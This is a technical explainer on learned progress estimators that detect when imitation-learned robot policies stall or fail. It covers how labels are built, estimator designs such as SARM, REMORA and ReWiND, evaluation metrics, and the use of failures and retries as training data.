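# Learned progress estimators for detecting robot policy failures and triggering recovery

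## What a progress monitor does and why imitation-learned robots need one

A progress monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's control software, estimates how far the task has advanced, and raises an alarm when progress stops or reverses. Researchers build them mainly for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations, because these robots often keep moving after something has gone wrong.

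Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The gripper closes beside the cup and grasps nothing, but the arm still lifts, moves to the shelf and hovers there until time runs out. Ordinary error checks detect nothing because no motor has faulted and no software has crashed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a missed grasp like this as the running example in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots. They point out that the cause could be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement, and that a closed gripper alone does not confirm a secure grasp. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) tests recovery from a missed grasp by starting the robot with an empty gripper next to a juice bottle and requiring it to lift the bottle clear of the shelf and hold it for three seconds.

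Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe the same fault in the entry that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long household tasks in simulation. Closing the gripper on empty air was one of the most common failures across all tasks. The robot then stayed stuck because the demonstrations contained almost no examples of a gripper reopening after it had closed. The team wrote a rule by hand that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where the demonstrations never show it closed. They report that the rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where grasps often failed, though they relied on quick experiments rather than controlled comparisons. The rule detects and recovers from only this one fault. Researchers train progress estimators to do the same for faults that nobody listed in advance.

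### Copying demonstrations, and how errors grow

A policy is the learned program that turns camera images and the robot's state, such as its joint angles, into movements. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded expert demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the policy learns to output the action the expert took after each recorded observation. The training signal does not depend on whether the task succeeds.

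In training, a policy sees only observations from an expert's runs. In a rollout, meaning one attempt at the task from start to success, failure or time limit, each observation depends on what the policy just did. After one mistake, the robot may face observations unlike any in the demonstrations and keep making mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how these mistakes add up. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations an expert meets, and the task lasts T steps, the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T more, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, a policy that always stayed on the expert's path would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound for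 the real rollout is 10. At 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 40.

This is a worst case, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners often find behavioral cloning effective. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a more pessimistic result than Ross and colleagues, finding that when actions are continuous, as a robot arm's are, the errors of simple policies can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look benign. How badly errors compound depends on the task and the demonstrations. In the BEHAVIOR data, whenever a human operator failed a step, the simulator rolled back to the start of that step, so the recordings are very clean. Larchenko and colleagues found that small deviations from these ideal paths often made the policy freeze or output random actions. Training one policy on all 50 tasks helped somewhat.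 It picked up fallen objects, which single-task versions did not, but it rarely learned to reopen its gripper after a missed grasp.

### Action chunks

Most current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, from one observation and execute part or all of it before using a new observation. The BEHAVIOR winner predicted 30 actions at a time and executed 26 of them, normally compressed into 20 control steps at 30 steps per second. The robot therefore acted for about two thirds of a second on a single set of images.

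Designers accept this delay because chunking raises success rates. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) measured 69% success for single-step policies and 89% for chunked ones on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They argue that much of the gain comes from relying on older observations, from before as much error had built up. A single-step policy using deliberately delayed observations reached 94% on the same tasks. Delay does not explain the whole gain, because on Tool Hang, a harder precision task, the delayed policy reached 52% and the chunked policy 75%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this difference to an effect like averaging over several models, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays.

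*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback. But slowing the growth of errors does not bring the robot back on course. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors and found that neither replaying the rest of the chunk nor letting the policy replan consistently shrank them. The robot therefore needs something outside the policy to detect when the task has gone off course.

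### From a value function to an alarm

Progress monitors usually start from a value function, which predicts the expected future reward from a given state. If every step earns a reward of −1 until the task succeeds, the value is the negative of the expected number of steps left. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a value function of this kind. They rescaled it so that 0 means success and −1 means the maximum number of steps left. During a rollout, its output rises as the task advances and drops when the robot makes a mistake.

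In the cup task, suppose the value is −60 when the arm starts to reach. Ten steps later, it should be about −50. If it is still −60, the robot has stalled, meaning it has kept acting without advancing the task. If the cup slips and rolls away, the value may fall to −90 because the robot now has more to do than when it started. An event like this that undoes progress is called a setback. Many systems instead output a progress score, usually from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Both kinds of model are progress estimators, and a monitor combines an estimator with a rule that turns its scores into alarms.

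The rule cannot trigger on every flat progress reading, because human demonstrators pause too. In one Libero task, Lazzati and colleagues saw them wait for several steps at a drawer handle before pulling. For the same reason, the method in *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) starts a recovery only when the lack of progress persists.

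The whole loop runs as follows:

observe → score → compare with a threshold → alarm → recover → resume

Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, built a progress monitor and recovery system for a simulated arm that performs three kitchen skills in a row. A skill often stalled because the previous one had left a drawer open, and the stalled skill's demonstrations did not include that scene. Their estimator scores a camera image at every third control step, taking about 6 milliseconds per image. The monitor computes the slope of the last eight scores, which span about a second, and raises an alarm when the slope stays too flat for three scores in a row. A separate learned skill then moves the drawer back, the arm returns to its home position, and the interrupted skill starts again. In one recorded run, the score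 rose to 0.48 during the reach and then stuck at 0.70. It fell to 0.00 after the scene was restored and ended at 0.99.

### Three kinds of failure

Even one policy on one simple task can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a policy that has to put a square piece on a peg. In some rollouts the square slipped out of the gripper, in others it landed tilted, and in others the gripper never picked it up. To design a monitor, it is useful to know what a failure looks like while it happens.

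A robot moves erratically when its successive plans contradict each other. An arm may jitter between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and then hit it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that alarms for erratic motion must come quickly, because the robot can knock things over or end up in a state that is hard to reset. A progress score reflects erratic motion only after the jitter has delayed the task or displaced an object. Detectors that compare successive action chunks, such as one half of Agia's Sentinel system, can raise an alarm sooner.

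A robot can move confidently without making progress, as when its empty hand hovers. According to *Rewind-IL* (2026), a policy pushed into unfamiliar states often keeps producing consistent actions while the task stalls, so a consistency check misses the failure. Wagh and colleagues tested a monitor that treated errors in predicting the next camera image as a sign of failure. It did worse than guessing because when a robot stalls, the next image is nearly identical to the last and very easy to predict. A progress score suits this case best, since a robot can move smoothly without bringing the cup closer to the shelf. These failures also leave more time to react, and Agia accepts slower detection for them.

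In other rollouts, the motion looks complete but the task is not done. Agia groups confident placements in the wrong spot with stalls, but unlike in a stall, the progress score may climb all the way to 1. When Wagh and colleagues moved their monitor to a real arm with only an outside camera, a failed grasp or dropped object was often not visible, and the arm still completed the placing motion. The BEHAVIOR winner had a related problem because a robot lifting a radio at the start of a task looks almost the same as one putting it back at the end. A progress estimator can detect such failures only if its inputs contain evidence of them, such as images from a wrist camera, the measured gripper width or a memory of earlier steps.

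All three kinds share a weakness. Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *To Err is Robotic* that the unfamiliar images that degrade a policy can also degrade a failure detector. A progress estimator trained on the same demonstrations as the policy has the same gaps in its training data.

### Measuring a monitor

Imagine 100 rollouts, of which 30 fail, and a monitor with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
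|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Successful rollouts | 7 | 63 | 70 |

Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of failures that the monitor detects, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on real failures, here 24 of 31, or 77%. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 7 of 70, or 10%. Papers often report its complement, the true negative rate (90%), and average that with recall to get balanced accuracy (85%).

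Precision depends on the policy as well as on the monitor, so a monitor's alarms may become less reliable as the policy improves. If only 5 rollouts in 100 fail, the same recall and false alarm rate yield 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones, and precision drops to about 30%.

Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The 30 failures and 70 successes form 2,100 pairs, and if the failure gets the more suspicious score in 1,890 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Wagh and colleagues report 0.903 in simulation. On the real arm they got 0.63 for familiar objects and 0.67 for new ones, but with 45 rollouts they could not distinguish either figure from chance. The policy and the tasks also changed between the two tests,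 so the camera may not explain the whole drop.

Detection delay is the time from the fault to the alarm. If a cup slips at second 8 and the alarm comes at second 11, the delay is three seconds. Agia and Xu and colleagues instead report detection time, counted from the start of the rollout, which doesn't require deciding when the fault began. But in Agia's scoring, an alarm at any moment of a failed rollout counts as a correct detection, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, so a monitor that raises alarms too readily can look both accurate and fast.

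### What the errors cost

A missed failure can damage an object or, as Gao and colleagues note, leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. A false alarm interrupts work that was going well, and the recovery may then spoil it. For example, if the current skill operates a drawer, a recovery that moves the drawer back undoes what the skill has just achieved. In one of the ten skill sequences that Wagh and colleagues tested, success fell from 27% to 17% with the full system running, which they attribute to false alarms.

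How sensitive a monitor should be depends on how much a missed failure and a false alarm each waste. Suppose a missed failure takes a person five minutes to clear up and a false alarm wastes 20 seconds. In the 100 rollouts above, the six misses would waste half an hour and the seven false alarms a little over two minutes. Leaving aside the time a justified recovery takes, a more sensitive threshold saves time as long as each additional failure caught brings fewer than 15 additional false alarms. A less sensitive monitor can be better when false alarms waste more relative to misses. *Reflex* (2026) describes a system that saves computation by replaying stored action chunks and uses a progress check to determine when to call the policy again. Each false alarm there triggers an unnecessary policy call, so the designers chose to tolerate mild slowdowns and have the check call the policy only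 when even an optimistic estimate of the robot's progress falls below that of the slower successful runs.

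## Training a progress estimator on successful demonstrations

Recordings of successful demonstrations can be labeled for progress without human annotation. The last frame shows the finished task, so each earlier frame can be labeled with the number of steps left. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this is the most common way to produce progress labels automatically. It assumes that later frames are closer to completion than earlier ones.

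### Two ways to label a frame

The first target is the number of steps left. It comes from the same reward as the value function described earlier, −1 per step until success. Without discounting, so that distant rewards count as much as near ones, the total from step t of a T-step demonstration is:

R(t) = −(T − t)

The first target, R(t) = t − T, is the negative of the number of steps remaining at step t of a T-step demonstration. The second is normalized time, t/T. At step 40 of a 100-step demonstration, R is −60 and t/T is 0.40. Within one demonstration, each target can be computed from the other, because t/T = 1 + R(t)/T.

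They diverge when demonstrations differ in length. Suppose the gripper closes on a cup at step 40 of the 100-step demonstration. A second operator spends 100 extra steps lining up the gripper, and a third does everything at half speed:

| Demonstration | Step of the grasp | Steps-left target | Normalized time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 40 | −60 | 0.40 |
| 200 steps, slow to line up the grasp | 140 | −60 | 0.70 |
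| 200 steps, half speed throughout | 80 | −120 | 0.40 |

Past delays don't affect the steps-left target, and the operator's overall speed doesn't affect normalized time. If the three images of the grasp look the same, an estimator that receives only the image must output the same value for all three. Training with squared error pushes that value towards the average label, which here is −80 for steps left and 0.50 for normalized time.

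*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator trained to predict the number of steps left learns the value function of whoever recorded the data. An estimator trained on human demonstrations therefore predicts how long a human operator would still need to finish the task. A slower policy will fall behind that prediction even when nothing is wrong.

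Papers also scale the target differently. Amin and colleagues use a scale where −1 stands for the task's maximum length. If that maximum is 200 steps, the three grasps above get −0.30, −0.30 and −0.60. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present their target in *SARM2* as following that work, but their formula divides by each recording's own length. The labels become −0.60, −0.30 and −0.60, which is normalized time minus one.

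Discounting the target makes the curve rise slowly at first and steeply near the goal. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (2021), Lee, Szot and colleagues trained a "goal proximity function" on the target δ^(T−t), with δ = 0.95, which equals 1 at the goal and shrinks by 5% for every step further away. They chose it because it trained better policies on most of their tasks than a linear target or a ranking did. It is less suitable for a monitor because an early stall barely changes the curve. In the 100-step demonstration, the target rises by only 0.02 between steps 30 and 40, but by 0.31 between steps 85 and 95. Wagh and colleagues base their alarm on the slope of the score because its level is low early in every skill, but with a discounted target the slope would be low there too.

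A monitor could convert the discounted score back into a number of remaining steps, as *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) does for a related value function. But the conversion magnifies errors far from the goal. With δ = 0.95, a score error of 0.01 becomes an error of a quarter of a step when 5 steps remain, and of four or five steps when 60 remain.

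With any of these targets, the labels only rise during a recording. The estimator's output can still fall during a rollout. For example, a dropped cup makes the scene resemble early frames, which have low labels. Ghasemipour and colleagues show this in a task where one robot arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. The expected number of steps left rose when the policy dropped the peg, stayed high while it held the peg at the wrong angle for insertion, and fell after it dropped the peg again and had a chance to grasp it correctly.

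### What the estimator outputs

The simplest estimator outputs one number. Many recent ones divide the range of progress into bins and output a probability for each. They are trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Amin and colleagues use 201 bins, so each bin covers about one second on a task with a maximum length of 200 seconds.

The extra outputs help when progress is ambiguous. Suppose a robot has to shelve two cups, and the gripper looks the same reaching for the first cup at 0.2 progress as reaching for the second at 0.7. If both moments are equally common in the data, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0.45, which is wrong for both. A distribution can put half its weight on each value. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out that this advantage disappears if the system averages over the bins,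 as Amin and colleagues do to obtain a single value. Their estimator, REMORA, instead picks the peak closest to its previous estimate.

A distribution can also show uncertainty before its average becomes informative. In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' examples, the socket begins to slip out of the left gripper. The slip is barely visible from one wrist camera and invisible from the others, but the prediction immediately spreads from a single peak near success to several peaks, one for a quick recovery and others for longer ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the method, so the examples do not show how often it catches a slip.

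Soft labels reduce the rounding errors that binning introduces. With bins at 0.40 and 0.41, a target of 0.404 becomes a label with 60% of its weight on the first bin and 40% on the second, which averages to exactly 0.404. Wang, Niu and colleagues train REMORA this way. Soft labels also reduce the penalty for near misses. When all the weight is on one bin, cross-entropy penalizes probability on the neighboring bin as heavily as probability at the other end of the scale.

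A ranking loss trains the estimator to score the later of two frames from the same demonstration higher, without giving either frame a numerical target. For example, training can minimize log(1 + e^−d), where d is the later score minus the earlier one. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the later one is higher by 2. Only the order of the frames matters, so slow and fast demonstrations impose the same constraints. However, the difference between two scores has no fixed meaning. A monitor that raises an alarm when the score rises too slowly needs equal amounts of progress to produce roughly equal rises, which a ranking loss does not ensure. The loss also still assumes that progress increases with time, so a frame late in a pause has to score higher than an identical frame at its start.

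Comparing demonstrations can help give matching frames in slow and fast recordings the same progress label. The labeler in *RAFAIL* (2026) outputs a positive increment for each frame and sums the increments so that progress runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of frames. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compares short clips from different demonstrations. When it judges two clips to show equal progress, training penalizes any difference between the labeler's scores for them beyond a set margin.

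### What the estimator receives

An arm's joint angles are easy to record, and they predict elapsed time in a demonstration well. If the arm is over the shelf near the end of every demonstration, an estimator can get a low training error from the joint angles without using the part of the image that shows the cup. Leaving the angles out of the inputs removes this shortcut.

The evidence for removing the arm's state from the estimator's input comes from policies. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), policies that received the arm's state relied on it too much and overfitted to the recorded paths. Removing it, with wide-angle wrist cameras to keep the relevant objects in view, raised average success on real robots from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*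 (2026) summarizes several other studies in which policies underused the images when the arm's state was an easier cue. A progress estimator can also rely too much on the arm's state, and the risk is arguably greater because its target is itself a measure of time. But removing the joint angles is only a partial fix, since the cameras usually show the arm as well. Removing the gripper width along with them may also discard useful evidence. Many estimators, including REMORA and SARM2, keep the robot's state as an input.

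A few hundred demonstrations contain many frames but little variety, so a common design freezes an image encoder pretrained on web data and trains only a smaller network on top. SARM2 does this with about 200 million parameters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared it with Robometer, a general-purpose progress model of about 4 billion parameters, which they adapted to the same ten tasks by training a small set of added weights. The adapted model still had a higher error than every smaller model trained from scratch on those tasks. They suggest that the limited adaptation reduced its accuracy, and that its pretraining favored the general meaning of a scene over fine motion.

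That does not rule out large models in general. Amin and colleagues trained a value function with a 670-million-parameter backbone on data from many tasks, and mixed in web data to prevent overfitting. By contrast, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress using only linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the internal activations of an existing VLA model, a large policy that takes images and a written instruction. The probes need only successful demonstrations for training, and the resulting monitor detected failures about as well as Robometer or better. It adds little computation because the policy has already processed the images, but it cannot use information that the policy's activations leave out.

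### Learning the clock instead of the task

In successful demonstrations of a robot picking up a cup, elapsed time, the arm's pose and the cup's state advance together, so an estimator can get a low training error from any one of them. The three diverge only when something goes wrong. After a missed grasp, time and the arm's pose continue to advance while the cup stays on the table, and an estimator that relies on time or pose will give the rollout a rising score.

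Wagh and colleagues argue that "a stalled robot cannot manufacture progress". This is plausible for an arm that hovers in one place, if the estimator does not infer progress from elapsed time, but it does not hold for an arm that makes the task's movements without accomplishing the task.

Testing on more successful demonstrations will not expose the problem, as Zhang and colleagues note, because elapsed time predicts progress well there too. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an example from T-shirt folding in *SARM*. They trained one version of their estimator with rewound clips, which show progress being undone, and one without. On held-out demonstrations, the version without them had a slightly lower error, 0.008 against 0.009. But when both versions sorted 36 real-robot rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures, the version with rewound clips got 35 right. The other got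 only 30, because it overestimated progress in rollouts where the robot failed or undid some of its work.

A model that receives a sequence of frames usually also receives a marker for each frame's position in the sequence, so it can estimate progress by counting frames. SARM makes this harder by marking only the first frame.

### Stage labels

Time-based labels are also noisy when operators work at different speeds. Flattening a crumpled T-shirt takes a few movements in one demonstration and many in another. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that the same state, a fully flattened shirt, could get a normalized-time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They therefore divided the task into stages, had annotators mark where each stage starts and ends, and gave each stage a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to its average share of the time across all demonstrations. The label for a frame is

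y = P + a · τ

where P is the combined share of the stages already finished, a is the share of the current stage, and τ runs from 0 to 1 during that stage.

Suppose that carrying the cup takes 40 steps and placing it takes 20 in each of the first two cup demonstrations from the table above. Reaching and grasping takes up 40% of the first recording and 70% of the second, so its average share is 55%. The average shares for carrying and placing are 30% and 15%. The end of the grasp is therefore labeled 0.55 in both recordings, whereas normalized time gave 0.40 and 0.70. Halfway through carrying, the label is 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.70 in both.

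SARM first predicts the stage and then the position within it. The main comparison was with ReWiND, an estimator of matched size that uses frame numbers as labels and also trains on rewound clips. On the 36 T-shirt rollouts, SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. SARM recognized all 12 failures, while ReWiND recognized 7. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM classified 30 rollouts correctly and ReWiND 28. SARM again recognized more failures, 11 of 12 against 7, but it misjudged two of the 12 successes, while ReWiND judged them all correctly. A monitor using SARM would therefore miss fewer failures than one using ReWiND, but possibly raise more false alarms. The test did not measure either effect directly, because it classified whole rollouts after they had ended.

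To use stage labels, someone has to define the stages and mark them in every recording. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded recordings that lacked a stage or contained a serious mistake. In their parcel task, Wang, Niu and colleagues instead give the robot credit for the centering stage from the start if the parcel already lies in the center.

Even with stage labels, τ still comes from the frame number within each stage. In the second cup demonstration, the progress label climbs steadily from 0 to 0.55 over 140 steps, even while the operator is lining up the gripper and getting no closer to a grasp. Stage labels correct the progress label at each boundary, so they help most when stages are short.

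### Images that look alike

Even with better labels, an estimator that receives a single frame sometimes cannot tell how far a task has progressed. Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has to move several objects, the first and second picking actions may look nearly identical. If the first object is out of view after being placed, the image does not show which pick is under way. In *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026), replacing the current image with a video sequence cut a progress model's average error by 38%, but video alone still performed poorly on most tasks. The model did better when it also received the initial and current images separately, because the video encoding lost spatial detail needed to compare them.

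SARM2 combines the first frame of the rollout with six recent frames, taken a second apart. The first frame helps show what has changed since the start, and the recent ones show motion. These frames don't capture an event that happened ten seconds ago and left no visible trace. REMORA, by Wang, Niu and colleagues, addresses this with a memory that it updates at every new frame. But a longer history also makes it easier to infer how much time has passed, so it can strengthen the shortcut that the other design choices try to remove, which is estimating progress from elapsed time.

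### From training rewards to monitors

Most of these estimators were first developed to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. A progress estimator can supply a reward at every step instead of only at the end. Lee and colleagues rewarded their policies for each increase in goal proximity. All their experiments were in simulation. In the robot-arm tasks, their proximity function received the exact positions of the gripper and the object, so it did not have to recognize a failed grasp from camera images.

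When the score was used as a reward, policies learned to seek out unfamiliar states whose scores were too high. To counter this, Lee and colleagues trained five copies of the function and lowered the reward where the copies disagreed. They also set the training target to 0 for every state the policy visited. They acknowledge that this second change also lowers the scores of the robot's successful attempts. In a monitor, it could cause false alarms on rollouts that are going well.

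In *PROGRESSOR* (2025), Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to camera images. Their model receives an initial image, a current image and a goal image, and predicts how far the current one lies between the other two. If these are frames 20, 40 and 60 of a video, the target is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.5. Any three frames in order make a training example, so one model can learn from many tasks and from videos of people. It outputs a normal distribution, which can widen to show uncertainty but has only one peak, so it cannot represent two separate stages as the likely ones. During reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to lower its estimates for the robot's own attempts to 90% of their previous value. This "push-back" helped on harder tasks, but on a simple reaching task performance declined as training went on. The researchers suspect that the model was penalizing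 behavior that had become nearly as good as the expert's.

By 2025, progress estimators had become part of large robot models. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict the next action and the number of steps left in the task. They then used a frozen copy to reward the robot for reducing the expected number of steps left, and to detect success when that number was very small. On a tabletop block-pushing task, practice amounting to 10% more robot time raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. *ProgVLA* (2026) adds a small progress head to a much smaller policy, with 0.1 billion parameters, and uses the head's output to give some demonstration steps more weight in training.

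Improved policy performance after training with an estimator is weak evidence that the estimator would make a good monitor. Zhang and colleagues caution that an improved policy does not prove that its reward tracks progress faithfully, since exploration and policy design also affect the result. Training can average out some errors over thousands of attempts, but a monitor has to assess a single rollout while it is still running. The estimators from Wagh and colleagues and *Progress Probes P²* are exceptions because they were built for monitoring and tested on detecting failures.

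## Adding mistakes, retries and failed runs to the training data

An estimator trained only on successful demonstrations is never trained to output a falling score. The score may still drop if a setback makes the scene look like an earlier stage. But if a cup tips over on the shelf or rolls off the table, no demonstration contains a similar image, so the training doesn't determine what score the estimator gives it.

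### High scores after a late failure

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) tested progress scores on 400 recordings of a real robot doing four tabletop tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate. Half were successful human demonstrations. The rest were rollouts of a trained policy, which succeeded 34 times and failed 166 times. In many of the failed rollouts, the task looked nearly finished before the robot dropped the object or stalled. The two progress models in the comparison, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, often kept giving high scores after the drop or stall.

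Dream2Reward itself does not estimate progress. It also trains only on successes, but it learns what the next half second of a successful run should look like. From the recent images and the instruction, it predicts how an encoded version of the camera image should change, then compares this prediction with the change that actually happened:

score = a · m − 0.3 · (1 − m)

Here a is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The factor m compares their sizes, and is 1 if they are equal and 0.5 if one is twice the other. A change in the right direction but half as large as predicted scores 0.35. A change of the predicted size in the opposite direction scores −1, and a scene in which almost nothing moves scores about −0.3.

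The test averaged each model's scores over a whole recording. The gap in the table is the average score in successes minus that in failures, after rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

| | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Dream2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gap | −0.107 | +0.253 | +0.376 |

Robo-Dopamine scored the failures higher than the successes on average. Robometer ranked the recordings almost as well as Dream2Reward, so progress models can do well on this test. Robometer's training also includes comparisons between better and worse rollouts, so it has learned from real failures.

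These figures probably overstate how well all three models would work as monitors. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, so a model could separate many of them from the failures by telling human motion from policy motion. Averaging scores over a whole recording also hides how they change over time. If a 20-second rollout goes wrong at second 18, 90% of the scores in its average come from before the failure.

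Including failures in the training data does not guarantee that the score will fall when the robot fails. Chen, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on the same labeled rollouts as their own model, SARM2. In their plotted rollouts of a robot folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, Robometer's score often rose while the robot was visibly struggling. SARM2's score leveled off or dipped at those moments, and dropped sharply at catastrophic failures.

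Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that labels based on normalized time keep rising through a failed run. If a cup falls halfway through a rollout, that frame is labeled 0.5, and the last frame, with the gripper empty, is labeled 1. Each method below replaces these labels around a mistake.

### Playing demonstrations backwards

The easiest replacement to produce requires no failed runs. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cuts a demonstration at a random frame and appends some of the preceding frames in reverse order. Cutting the 100-step cup demonstration at step 45, just after the grasp, and rewinding 15 steps produces labels that rise to 0.45 and then fall to 0.30. The video then seems to show the gripper grasping the cup and letting it go.

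The estimator ranked failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts from 17 simulated tasks it had not trained on. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 when the training data included rewound clips and 0.56 when it did not. The benefit was smaller on successful demonstrations. Adding rewound clips raised the correlation between score and time from 0.69 to 0.79 for new tasks, but for the training tasks it was already 1.00 without them.

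Reversed video can show impossible events, such as liquid rising from a bowl into a jug when a pouring demonstration is played backwards. A reversed grasp also differs from a real drop. In the reversed clip, the arm lowers the cup to exactly where it stood, opens the gripper and backs away. In a real drop, the cup falls, bounces and may roll, while the arm continues towards the shelf. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that this does no harm because the estimator will never encounter them in use.

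That argument applies to the impossible clips, but not to the missing real failures. As Nie and colleagues note, reversing or repeating frames cannot produce a failure state that the demonstrations do not contain. Every frame of a rewound clip comes from a success, so the arm's pose and the cup's position still match as they do in a demonstration. An estimator that counts frames will get the rewound part wrong, and training will correct it. But an estimator that infers progress from the arm's pose can fit the rewound clips perfectly and could still give a rising score to an arm that moves to the shelf without the cup.

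### Marking the moment of a retry

Human demonstrations often contain real mistakes, such as when an operator misses a grasp and tries again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries to train an estimator called ReTVL. For each retry, an annotator marks only the moment when the correction begins. Three annotators disagreed about this moment by 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake and 0.66 seconds for the end of the recovery. Labeling took about 43 seconds per recording.

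The marked moment should be a low point in the score. ReTVL learns this from pairs of frames within 2.4 seconds of the retry. A frame well before or after the retry should score higher than one within 0.2 seconds of it. Of two frames on the same side, the one farther from the retry should score higher. The loss for a pair is a version of the ranking loss described earlier:

loss = w · log(1 + e^(−d/0.1))

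Here d is the score of the frame that should be higher minus the score of the other. Because d is divided by 0.1, a lead of 0.2 reduces the loss as much as a lead of 2 did in the earlier version. The weight w falls from 0.72 at 0.4 seconds from the retry to 0.14 at 2.4 seconds, because frames farther away are less certain to belong to the mistake or its correction. Frames outside these windows keep their normalized-time labels, which set the overall scale. For failed recordings, the label at the end is 0.

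Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 recordings for each of four real-robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel, and tested it on 20 others per task. In the table below, the first column is the rank correlation between score and time in clean successes. The second column is the share of retries at which the score was lower than its average over the previous one second. The third column shows how well retries can be located from drops in the score, measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

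| Estimator | Order in clean successes | Lower at the retry | Locating retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 0.237 |
| Value function based on Amin and colleagues' | 0.985 | 29.6% | 0.372 |
| Trained on a target with drops added by hand | 0.994 | 48.6% | 0.510 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 0.797 |

Robometer tied for the best ordering on clean successful runs but scored worst on retries, so a test using only clean demonstrations would have favored the estimator least able to detect these mistakes.

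ReTVL learns mainly from mistakes that somebody corrected immediately. Qin and colleagues excluded long stretches of wrong behavior, corrections that did not help, and cases where an object fell out of reach, which are the kinds of failures a monitor most needs to detect. An operator who misses the cup starts correcting within a second or two, whereas a policy may carry its empty gripper to the shelf and hover there. The retry labels teach the estimator what the missed grasp looks like, but not the long stretch of wrong behavior that follows when nobody corrects the mistake.

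### Making the target fall

REMORA, the estimator by Wang, Niu and colleagues, learns from numerical targets instead of comparisons. Annotators mark the stages of the task, as for SARM, and also mark the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a drop. The target rises in a straight line through each stage until an error begins. During the error, it falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

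Here α is the slope before the error, v is the target when the error begins, and L is the length of the error in frames. After the error, the target rises with a new slope that brings it to the stage's end value, B, in the n frames that remain:

new slope = (B − (v − βL)) / n

Suppose the target has reached 0.40, with a slope of 0.002 per frame, when a 50-frame error begins. Since v/L is 0.40/50 = 0.008, the target falls at the smaller rate, 0.002 per frame, and drops by 50 × 0.002 = 0.10, to 0.30. If 100 frames then remain until the stage ends at 0.60, the new slope is (0.60 − 0.30)/100 = 0.003. The v/L limit matters only near the start of the task, where it keeps the target from falling below 0.

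With this rule, the size of the drop depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot has to redo. If a cup slips out of the gripper and annotators mark only the ten frames of its fall, the target drops by 0.02, even though the robot has to repeat the whole grasp. During the recovery in the example, the target also rises one and a half times as fast as before the error, because it has to reach 0.60 on time.

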